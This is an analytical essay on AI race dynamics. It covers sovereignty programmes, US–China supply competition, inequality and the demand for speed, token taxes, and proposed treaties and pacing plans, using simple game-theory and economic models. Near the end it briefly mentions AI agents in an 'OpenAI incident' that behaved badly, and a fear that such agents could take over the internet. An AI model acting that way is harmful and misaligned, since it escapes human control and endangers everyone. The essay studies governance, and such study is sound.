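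Countries' spending on AI sovereignty and the fear behind it are well documented, but it is much less clear that they lead to racing. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) lists typical policies: keeping data in the country, building national clouds and developing models that work in several languages. If a country develops a model that handles its national language well, for example, that gives OpenAI no reason to skip a safety test.

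These programmes may still intensify the race indirectly, because much of what they buy is American and the income helps the leaders build more compute. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell sovereignty packages, which Stanford HAI concludes often shift a country's dependence rather than end it. If full independence requires data centres on national territory owned by domestic companies, only the United States, China and a few European countries qualify in the Oxford census. Most of the chips in those European data centres still come from Nvidia.

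China's drive for self-reliance in chips is the clearest case of fear of dependence pushing a country to compete at the frontier. China had the money, engineers and domestic market to do so. France and the United Arab Emirates have some of these advantages and their own developers, Mistral and G42, which *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) ranks behind the American and Chinese leaders. Fear of dependence is therefore most likely to create new racers among rich or large countries that are already fairly close to the frontier.

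### Competing to supply everyone else

The United States and China both want other countries to build on their technology. American companies are stronger in chips and cloud services. China has more to offer in open models, which a government can run without paying a foreign company for each use.

China's weakness is hardware. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Because China is short of chips at home, it has few to spare for customers abroad.

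China also offers training and a say in the rules. It announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum for the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure programme. About 40 states, mainly from the Global South, have joined workshops under the initiative, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025).

Both countries have laws that can force their companies to hand over data stored abroad, so a government that rents cloud services from either country's companies gives a foreign state some legal power to obtain its data. Buyers can sometimes get better terms by making the suppliers compete with each other. The Gulf states, for example, offer developers energy and capital, as the Carnegie Endowment describes.

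This competition is documented, but its effect on safety is debatable. If customers find it hard to switch, the first supplier in a market keeps them for years, which makes early release more tempting. However, a ministry with a small budget is more likely to choose a cheap, adequate model than the newest one, which gives developers more reason to cut prices than to advance the frontier. Small budgets also favour open models, which create a different danger because a developer that finds a serious fault cannot recall the copies.

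### Access before restraint

Poorer countries have little reason to support limits on a technology they do not yet have. Two UN General Assembly resolutions from 2024 show how far priorities differ. The United States promoted one on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and China promoted one on helping countries build the capacity to use it.

European and other developed countries were the main early sponsors of the American text, along with a few African and Asian states. Developing countries from Africa, Asia and the Middle East were the early sponsors of the Chinese text. Each text then led to a "Group of Friends". According to Natorski, about 70 countries belong to the group led by the United States and Morocco, and about 80 belong to the one led by China and Zambia.

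The split between rich and poor countries appears only in the sponsorship. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, and many more countries eventually sponsored each one. The most consistent opposition to UN resolutions on AI has come from Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus, which is not a division between rich and poor. Neither resolution called for a halt to frontier AI development, so the episode shows that many developing countries give access a high priority, but not that they would reject restraint.

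The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) tries to satisfy both demands by linking safety to an equal right for every country to develop and use AI. It appeared again as a research paper in November 2026. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who doubts that China is racing to AGI. Most of the contributors work for Chinese institutions and companies, including Alibaba and Tencent.

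On safety, they want countries to monitor frontier models together and to be able to suspend dangerous research quickly. On development, they want rich countries to share technology and international banks to finance computing centres. They note that, relative to income per head, AI chips often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost developed countries. Under their proposal, countries with the leading developers would also take more responsibility for assessing the risks, just as rich countries have greater obligations under climate agreements.

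The bargain is plausible because it offers poorer countries something for supporting safety rules. But the World Internet Conference also criticises export controls and "technological blockades", so Washington may see the proposal as a way for China to get chips. The conference's claim that developing countries put access, skills and local uses first fits the sponsorship pattern at the UN, but the conference provides no survey of what those countries would accept in exchange for a slower race.

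### Little to bargain with

A country may want the leaders in AI development to slow down but have no way to make them. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that 118 of the 193 UN members took part in none of seven major initiatives on AI governance, and that only the seven wealthy members of the G7 took part in all of them. This is good evidence that many countries are absent from these initiatives, but weaker evidence that they are powerless, because some of the initiatives came from bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, which most countries cannot join.

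Taking part in international AI talks does not guarantee influence. More than 60 countries endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit of February 2025, but the United States refused to sign. Chesterman argues that the design of institutions cannot be separated from the distribution of power, which lies partly with states and partly with a few companies.

Compute can be a source of power because a state can enforce its rules most easily on data centres within its borders. Lehdonvirta and colleagues warn that other states may contest laws that reach beyond those borders. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that whoever controls the compute can disregard countries' rules when they matter most, unless those countries have some capacity of their own to fall back on. It suggests that countries outside the United States and China pool their compute.

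A country can also have leverage without a leading developer. The Netherlands has ASML's machines, and Taiwan has TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The European Union can set conditions for access to a large market.

Racing is more likely when other countries are too weak to penalize the racers, because the racers can then ignore the harm they do to others. In the first RAND example, the payoff is 7 for racing alone and 6 for joint restraint, so both countries race. Suppose the rest of the world could impose a penalty of 2 on any country that races, perhaps by closing its markets. The payoff for racing alone would fall to 5, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust game. This argument comes from the model, and nobody has shown that a group of countries could impose such a penalty on the United States or China.

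### When fewer countries must agree

The concentration that leaves most countries with little influence could also make an agreement easier to reach. In Poleg's chart of data from Epoch's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. A limit on the largest training runs would at first need the consent of these two governments, and probably the help of the few countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines.

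Countries need less trust in each rival to hold back when there are fewer rivals. In the earlier trust game with a C of 5, a country held back only if it was more than 80% sure that its rival would too. Suppose it gives each rival a 90% chance of holding back, whatever the others do. It is then 90% sure that nobody else will race if it has one rival and 81% sure if it has two, so it holds back in both cases. With three rivals, it is only 73% sure, so it races. Applying the two-country threshold to larger groups is a simplification, but fewer competitors usually mean less danger in the Armstrong model too.

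*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is also easier to control than the other ingredients of AI, because chips are physical objects that officials can count and restrict, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. It recommends testing such controls in pilot studies before relying on them widely, much as the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways of detecting nuclear explosions.

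Compute is concentrated in a few countries, but whether this makes cooperation easier is still untested. Frontier AI development has been largely limited to the United States and China for years, and they have not agreed to slow down. Having few competitors can even raise the stakes, because a country with only one serious rival may hope that winning will bring lasting dominance.

AI capability may also become less concentrated. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, performs comparably on several tests. Small models still trail in other respects, but if efficient methods keep spreading, an agreement between two governments could cover less of the danger each year. Countries outside the agreement would then be more able, and perhaps more inclined, to ignore it.

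### Which gaps are safer to close

Helping a low-income country use AI in its clinics and schools adds almost nothing to the race. A few thousand chips or cheap access to someone else's model will not enable a country where most people lack internet access to train a frontier model. The same help is more likely to add a competitor if it goes to a country that already has money, plentiful electricity and skilled engineers.

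Access to AI can also turn an indifferent country into a supporter of restraint. For example, a country might have cheap power but be unable to build frontier AI. A developer that wants to escape an international limit offers it 3 points to host a data centre. The renewed race would do the country 2 points of harm, so if the agreement gives it nothing, it gains 1 point by accepting. If the agreement gives it access to AI worth 2 points, which it would lose by breaking the rules, refusing is worth 2 points and accepting is still worth 1, so it does better to refuse.

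The result depends on the country losing its access if it cheats. A supplier can switch off a cloud service, but it cannot take back a downloaded model and would struggle to recover chips that are already in another country's data centre. Permanent transfers give a country more independence, which is what many governments want from sovereign AI, but also less to lose by abandoning the agreement.

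Restricting access temporarily keeps the number of developers small, but it may push capable countries towards self-reliance, as critics of the export controls warn. Poor countries cannot respond this way, so the restriction denies them the benefits of AI without removing a likely competitor. The World Internet Conference proposal would share computing power, algorithms and data so that latecomers can catch up quickly. Sharing these could win support for safety rules among countries that only want to use AI, but it could also help a few others reach the frontier.

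## How unequal gains within countries affect the demand for speed

AI can also benefit some people at the expense of others within the countries that lead its development. In February 2026, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described a possible "jobless boom", in which the economy grows while AI leaves many people "essentially unemployable", according to Fortune (2026). Shareholders in AI companies would gain from such a boom and wage earners would lose, so its effect on the race depends on which group has more influence over the pace of AI development.

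### Private gains and shared risk

In a hypothetical country of 100 people, ten own the AI companies. Releasing a new system now, rather than after another year of tests, would bring in an extra 100 points. The owners would collect 75, or 7.5 each, and the other 90 people would share 25, or about 0.3 each. The early release would also add a 5% chance of a disaster that takes 40 points from each person, an expected loss of 2 points each.

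On balance, each owner gains 5.5 points and each of the others loses about 1.7. The country's expected net loss is 100 points, but the owners control the companies, so the release goes ahead unless the others can stop it. If all 100 people shared the income equally, each would gain 1 point and lose 2, and nobody would want the early release.

Unequal gains can also turn people against a system worth having. Suppose the early release brings in 300 points at the same risk. With equal shares, each person would gain 3 points and lose 2. With the original split, each owner gains a net 20.5 points, while each of the other 90 people loses a net 1.2 or so. In a vote, those 90 would block a release that could have made everyone better off.

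A company that expects to win may prefer a race to joint restraint, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out. With the payoffs of the first RAND example (10 for winning, 2 for losing, minus 3 for racing), joint restraint is worth 6 to each side. A company that is 90% sure of winning expects 6.2 from a race, so it has no reason to sign an agreement. The paper argues that nobody knows the winner in advance, and that the danger to everyone should still make restraint the better choice. But companies can misjudge their chances, and two rivals that are each 90% sure of winning would both race, even though at least one must be wrong.

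### Who owns capital and who lives on wages

In the United States, the richest tenth of households hold nearly three-quarters of the wealth and the bottom half hold about 2%, according to a central bank survey that Barr cited in November 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Households between the middle and the top tenth own 17% of publicly traded shares by value, and Fortune puts the bottom half's holdings at about 1%, which leaves roughly 82% for the top tenth.

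Ownership of AI companies is probably more concentrated still. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares American Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, and the paper says ownership of technology start-ups is even more unequal. Capital can be more concentrated than earnings from work because there is a limit to how much work one person can do, but not to how much capital they can own.

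Workers' share of US income is falling. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. The Main Street Independent (2026), in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, attributes this figure to the Commerce Department and notes that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. Corporate profits have reached a record share, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026).

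The government's other main measure of labour's share, which covers only businesses outside farming, was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). It was 66.2% at the end of 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026) and 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). In the year to that quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation.

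It is unclear how much of this decline AI has caused. Labour's share began to fall in 2001, long before chatbots, although the past year's drop was particularly steep. Barr listed three explanations from earlier research: technology that reduces the demand for workers, less competition within industries, and weaker bargaining power. Changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital also account for part of the fall. The ownership figures are more useful for predicting who would benefit if AI did shift income from wages to profits.

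Engineers and governments, as well as owners, have a stake in rapid AI development. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the best AI engineers attract pay offers in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Irwin and colleagues cite a White House estimate that investment in AI raised American GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025. Growth on that scale gives a president a reason to resist a slowdown even before AI replaces any workers.

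Amodei is a partial exception because he has called for pacing even though he leads a company that would profit from speed. Karpf thinks his concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and describes a potential market of $30 trillion, and Karpf observes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals would favour Anthropic, which is ahead. A leader does have less to lose from a slowdown that also binds its rivals, so his call for pacing is weak evidence about whether owners would accept a slowdown that ended their lead.

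### A scramble for wealth before AI arrives

People who fear ending up without a share in AI might try to get rich before it arrives. Maresca (2025) builds an economic model of this competition for wealth in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*.

In the model, AI takes over all human work at once. The wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI, and richer households control more of it. A household's share of the AI labour is proportional to

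*(household's wealth / average wealth)^λ*

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when AI arrives. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more AI labour. It gets 21% more if λ is 2 and 46% more if λ is 4.

Maresca takes the chances of AI arriving in each year from two sources: the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting website Metaculus, which gave more weight to an early arrival. These are the one-year interest rates at the start of the scramble:

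| λ | Cotra's forecast | Metaculus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 17.7% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 18.5% |

Interest rates rise because owning capital brings a claim on future AI labour in addition to an ordinary return, while lending brings only interest. Lenders therefore want extra interest to compensate for giving up that claim. Most of the increase occurs as λ goes from 0 to 1, so even dividing AI labour in proportion to wealth (λ = 1) is enough to make people compete for capital.

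However, no household gets ahead. Maresca assumes that all households start with the same wealth and beliefs, so they save the same amount and end up with equal shares of the AI, having consumed less in the meantime. This is another prisoner's dilemma, because a household that stopped saving while the others continued would fall behind. Households in the model initially save around 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. Most real households also do not expect AI to transform the economy as soon as these forecasters do.

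Households in the model compete for wealth, but they cannot affect when AI arrives because the arrival probabilities are fixed in advance. The idea that this competition would speed up development is a reasonable inference, not a result of the model. People who want a claim on AI might buy shares in the companies building it, which would help those companies pay for researchers and data centres. Maresca acknowledges that private research spending probably affects the pace of AI but leaves this out to keep the model manageable. For companies that borrow, interest rates of 10 to 16% could instead slow development by making new data centres much more expensive.

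If households differed in wealth, they might also disagree about when AI should arrive. Richer households would want it to arrive while they were still ahead, and poorer ones would want more time to save. With λ at 4, a household with twice another's wealth would control 16 times as much AI labour, so both would care a great deal about the date.

### How much risk growth is worth

Households in Maresca's model risk only their relative wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept for faster growth. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

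In the simplest version, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a percentage *g* and has a probability δ of killing everyone. Jones measures the value of a year of life, *v*, in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. Society should keep using the AI as long as

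*δ × v < g*

Suppose *g* is 10% and δ is 1%. The cost is 6% of a year's consumption and the benefit is 10%, so society should start. As people get richer, they have more to lose, so *v* rises, and society should stop when it reaches 10. If δ is 2%, the initial cost is 12%, so society should never start. Jones chose both values of δ for illustration, so the model cannot show whether real AI is worth the risk.

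The time it takes for *v* to reach 10 depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. With δ at 1%, Jones gets these results:

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit. On Jones's numbers, wellbeing is 6 today, reaches 6.5 at twice today's consumption, and approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. Unlimited wealth would then justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Jones's fuller model halves this to about 7%, because ordinary growth would have made people richer anyway.

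Longer lives can justify much more risk than extra wealth can. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, society should accept a one-time risk of up to about 5%. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit would rise to 29%. Old or ill people may therefore have a strong reason to want speed even if they own no shares, provided they would get the new treatments.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion about AI that takes over most important decisions. A planner acting for all of humanity, with a realistic dislike of risk, would pay a great deal to reduce the chance of extinction and might choose not to build such AI at all. No such planner exists, and they expect competition to push companies into handing decisions over to AI even when the companies would prefer to keep people in charge.

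### When few gain and everyone bears the risk

In Jones's model, everyone has the same gain and faces the same risk. The rule above can be used to calculate the effect of unequal gains, but the result is an inference from the model.

In a hypothetical group of ten people whose average consumption is 1, one owner consumes 3 and the other nine consume about 0.78 each. AI would add 10% a year to the group's total consumption. Each person applies Jones's rule, comparing the percentage rise in their own consumption with the risk to their own life. With γ at 2, for example, the owner's *v* is 20. If the owner collects three-quarters of the gain, the owner's consumption rises by 25%, so the highest risk the owner would accept is 25% divided by 20, or about 1.3% a year.

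| Highest acceptable risk of extinction per year | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, collecting 75% of the gain | 3.5% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Each of the others, sharing 25% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Owner, if all ten gain equally | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Each of the others, if all ten gain equally | 2.2% | 2.9% | 3.7% |

Compared with an equal split, collecting most of the gain makes the owner willing to accept 7.5 times as much risk, and the other nine willing to accept nearly three-quarters less. If the annual risk is 1% and γ is 2, the owner wants to go ahead and the others do not.

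When γ is 3, however, the owner would refuse a risk that the others would take, because the owner already lives so well that even three-quarters of the gain is not worth it. Jones notes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for higher living standards. The claim that owners favour speed because they receive most of the gains is therefore weaker when the risk is extinction. It still holds if extra wealth keeps its value for them, or if they also want power or victory over a rival. The claim is stronger for harms that money can soften, such as unemployment or damaged public services, because owners can avoid much of the harm.

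Splitting the gains equally makes the owner more cautious and the other nine people much less cautious. Sharing the gains within a country would therefore slow development if owners set the pace, but could speed it up if the majority did.

### Public demands to slow down

Many Americans would have little to fall back on if AI took their jobs. In another central bank survey that Barr cited, 31% of respondents in 2025 did not have the cash for a $500 emergency.

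They have some historical reason to worry. Irwin and colleagues point to Britain between 1790 and 1830, when output per worker rose quickly but real wages stagnated. Power looms replaced hand-weavers, who had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. New factory jobs eventually followed, but they came too late to help workers who had lost their livelihoods 30 years earlier.

IFP's fear that a backlash could produce broad bans on new data centres is plausible because data centres, unlike AI research, are visible and local. Such a ban could restrain a race more than many safety rules, since developers need compute. But it would restrict chips for a hospital as well as chips for a dangerous training run. A ban in one state could also move construction to another.

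There is less evidence about how many voters would support such measures. The poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, in which most Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, does not show how much income or growth people would give up for slower AI development. Fear of extinction and fear of unemployment also lead to different demands. A worker who mainly fears losing a job might accept rapid development in return for a secure income, whereas someone who fears extinction would not.

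Workers may also lose political influence as AI improves. Governments currently need people to work and pay taxes. Irwin and colleagues compare a government funded by tax revenue from AI to one funded by oil, which has less reason to look after its citizens. The comparison is inconclusive, since Norway has combined large oil revenues with democracy and generous public services. If it is even partly right, public demands to slow down will have the most force early, before wages and income tax revenue have shrunk.

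### Why rivalry makes redistribution harder

A government could reduce both the owners' incentive to rush and the workers' resentment by taxing the gains from AI and sharing the proceeds, but it has to consider what other countries will do.

Suppose two countries each host AI companies with profits of 100. If both tax these profits at 30%, each collects 30. If one cuts its rate to 25% and attracts half of the other's profits, it collects 37.5 and the other collects 15. If both cut their rates, each collects 25. Each country collects more by cutting its rate, whatever the other does, so both end up with less money to redistribute. This prisoner's dilemma over tax can arise even when neither country is racing to build AI.

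The threat of relocation has some basis. Irwin and colleagues cite research showing that innovative firms and inventors tend to move to places with lower taxes. A company can also transfer ownership of its software to an affiliate in a low-tax country without moving any staff. An American AI developer is unlikely to move to China to save tax, so the main competition probably comes from friendly countries with low rates. American politicians may still worry that a tax would leave their companies less to spend on the race with China.

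Countries that only buy AI services face a different kind of pressure. When several European governments introduced taxes on digital services, which fell largely on American companies, the United States threatened tariffs against countries that kept them. Irwin and colleagues, who draw on 2018 research for this example, expect similar resistance to taxes on AI. They suggest that countries act together, and note that the European Union adopted its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. Those laws show that a large market can withstand pressure, although they regulate companies instead of taxing them.

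Companies already argue against safety rules by saying that any burden on American developers helps China, and they could use the same argument against taxes. It is stronger against some taxes than others. A heavy tax on profits could reduce spending on research and data centres. A tax on AI services sold to American consumers would apply equally to Chinese companies selling in the United States. But users could avoid it by downloading a free open model and running it themselves, and many of the best open models are Chinese.

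### Would a token tax help?

Irwin and colleagues want researchers to prioritize a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models, which companies usually bill by the token. With a 10% tax, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed. The tax would apply only to final consumers, so a business using AI to make its products would not pay it. Small AI companies would also be exempt.

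The main advantage of the tax is that the country where the customer lives collects it, wherever the company keeps its data centres. This makes it harder to avoid by relocating than a tax on profits. It would also give countries without their own AI companies some revenue from the technology.

Enforcement is more difficult. A company could report fewer tokens than it sold, and some models generate hidden reasoning that outsiders cannot count. The same sentence can also produce a different number of tokens in different models or languages. Irwin and colleagues propose three lines of defence:

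- **Records from cloud companies.** The firms that run the models would check the developers' token counts.
- **Standard rates.** If those checks failed, the developer would pay according to the average use of each type of model.
- **Inspection.** As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model generated its answers.

The first two methods do not work reliably yet, so a tax introduced today would depend on the most intrusive one. None of the methods easily covers a company that secretly runs an open model on its own chips. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to help find such companies.

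Some of these measures may be unnecessary. A 10% tax on the bill is close to an ordinary sales tax, and inspectors could often check it against customers' payments without counting tokens. Token counts would matter more for flat-rate subscriptions and free services. Irwin and colleagues also prefer tokens to computing operations as a tax base because a more efficient model can produce the same answer with half the computation. But if the price per token also halves, a percentage tax on the bill raises half as much money.

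The tax would do little to slow a race, partly because it is designed not to discourage investment in AI and therefore exempts business customers. Companies could also pass the tax on through higher prices, so that consumers would pay for the redistribution instead of owners. Even a tax that fell entirely on owners would have to be very high to change their incentives. In the country of 100 people, each owner gained 7.5 from the early release and expected to lose 2. A 10% tax would reduce the gain to 6.75, and only a tax above 73% would reduce it below the expected loss.

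Growiec and colleagues think lasting redistribution has to reach the owners of capital. They expect AI software to become abundant because it is easy to copy, while the chips and robots it needs stay relatively scarce and earn a growing share of income. They favour taxing capital to pay everyone a basic income, or giving everyone a stake in the capital. A capital tax would reach the owners more directly than a tax on AI tokens, but capital can move abroad more easily than consumers. Unless governments can agree on rates with other countries, they have to choose between a tax that is hard to escape and one that reaches the people who gain most.

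Redistribution can still make a safer release acceptable. In the version where the early release brought in 300 points, a 50% tax on the owners' gains, shared among the other 90 people, would leave everyone better off, some slightly and others considerably. But if people receive a share of AI profits, they have a reason to want those profits to grow quickly, and a government that depends on the revenue has a reason to avoid a pause. Payments that don't depend on how fast AI advances would protect people who lose their jobs without giving them a stake in speed, but the government would need another source of money when AI profits fell.

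## Proposed agreements to limit or slow AI development

Agreements to limit AI development address foreign rivals directly, whereas redistribution within a country does not restrain them. Such agreements can reduce what a developer gains by racing, increase the downsides of racing, or give each side more reason to trust the other.

The most detailed of the strict proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes letting development continue unless auditors find an unacceptable risk. Amodei and IFP want to slow the riskiest kinds of AI research without stopping progress. *Superintelligence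 Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on the threat of sabotage.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who must take part | What happens to violators | How the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs, research into better methods, unmonitored chips | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | Members decide that superintelligence would be safe |
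| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Large models that auditors consider too dangerous | At least the United States and China | Each state enforces the rules at home | Auditors accept the risk |
| Amodei's pacing plan | The use of new models to build their successors | American companies, then other democracies, and China if possible | Mainly a matter for national law | The waiting period for each model runs out |
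| IFP's pacing plan | Automated AI research past a danger threshold | The United States, with guidelines shared with China | Incentives to move resources elsewhere | Safety work allows the research to resume |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Any bid for dominance through superintelligence | Nobody has to sign | Rivals attack the project | No agreed end |

### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

Under MIRI's draft, members would ban new training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

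The ceiling for further training of existing models is 10²³ operations. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and nobody can withdraw the ones they have published. Members could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Within 120 days, members would also have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared site open to monitoring. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for banned training.

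Limits on compute alone would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would, after two years, match one that had previously needed nine times as many. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues later estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year, which would make the two-year gain 36-fold.

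The treaty would therefore also ban research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea. They think governments could enforce this ban by interviewing technical researchers and tracking their employment, since the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 of them.

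The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the treaty, and it could act only if both agreed. The council could amend the treaty without the consent of other treaty members. A French company, for example, would need permission from both Washington and Beijing for a medium-sized training run. Non-members would fare worse because members could not normally sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, though they could still rent monitored chips in member countries. These terms give countries that mainly want to use AI a good reason to join, but offer little to countries that want independence from foreign suppliers.

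Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join because a smaller group could not hold back AI development for long. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years.

Members would respond to a violation with trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. If these failed, any member could take "Protective Actions", such as hacking, seizing chips or bombing data centres, against the violator, even if the violator had not signed the treaty. These actions would have to be a proportionate last resort, with a public explanation and no annexation of territory. The council could not condemn the United States or China, because each could block the decision. Each would instead be deterred by the action the other might take on its own.

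The RAND researchers' first example gives an idea of how large the penalty would have to be. If inspectors might catch a country that races alone, restraint can hold when

*C + chance of detection × penalty > (½ − x)(A − B)*

With A at 10, B at 2, C at 3 and *x* at zero, the right side is 4. The penalty must exceed 2 if the chance of detection is 50%, and 10 if the chance is 10%. Monitoring therefore raises the expected penalty for racing, as well as giving each side a reason to trust the other.

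The example is too favourable to the treaty, because in both the RAND model and Roussel and colleagues' model, one country still wins the prize under joint restraint. A government would have to fear a much larger penalty before it would agree to go without AGI for decades.

The treaty also limits training more tightly than the use of finished models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models could do little to advance superintelligence through their own research. They warned that later models might do more, and that governments would then need more intrusive controls on AI use. IFP has since found evidence that AI companies are automating more and more of their research, so a treaty signed today would probably need some of those controls.

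### Limits that depend on evidence of danger

Scholefield and colleagues would use training compute only as a first filter. If a model's training compute exceeded a certain amount, government AI safety institutes would test the model during training, with access to its inner workings. Other auditors would check the developer's security and management. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to pause the model's development, ideally even in a military project.

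The institutes would also choose the threshold. Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set theirs from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range that shows how little agreement there is on when a model becomes risky enough to regulate.

A government that doubts the danger of AI could sign this treaty without giving up much, because development would continue unless the auditors found something serious. A finding that triggered a pause should also raise the government's estimate of C, the harm from racing, and so make restraint more attractive. But an alarming result would probably come when a developer was close to a powerful system, which is when restraint is hardest to maintain in the RAND researchers' repeated game.

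An official who wanted to continue could also dispute the result. The British institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, and they cannot easily prove danger either. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, notes that a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests tests designed to convince sceptical policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon.

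The two governments would need to trust each other's auditors as well. An institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, so the United States would have to accept Chinese assessments of Chinese models, and China would have to accept American assessments of American models. Each institute might be lenient towards companies that its government wanted to win the race.

Because each state would enforce the treaty at home, the treaty alone would do little to deter racing. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade one of the most promising incentives. In one scheme they describe, countries that met international standards would restrict trade in AI products with countries that did not. Such restrictions could work like the penalty of 2 in the earlier example if the excluded country needed the trade.

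### Slowing down without stopping

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask for the slowdown itself. They argued that companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the ability to slow down would help.

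IFP notes that the letter gave no specific justification for these claims, but finds some support for the first. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, used a simple model to forecast that AI will do over 99% of the tasks in AI research by 2032. However, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities.

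In September, Amodei argued more urgently for pacing. He feared that within six to 12 months, more capable AI agents that behaved as badly as those in the OpenAI incident could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He also thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to reveal the problems that matter now.

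His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

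In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined an American law based on this plan. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

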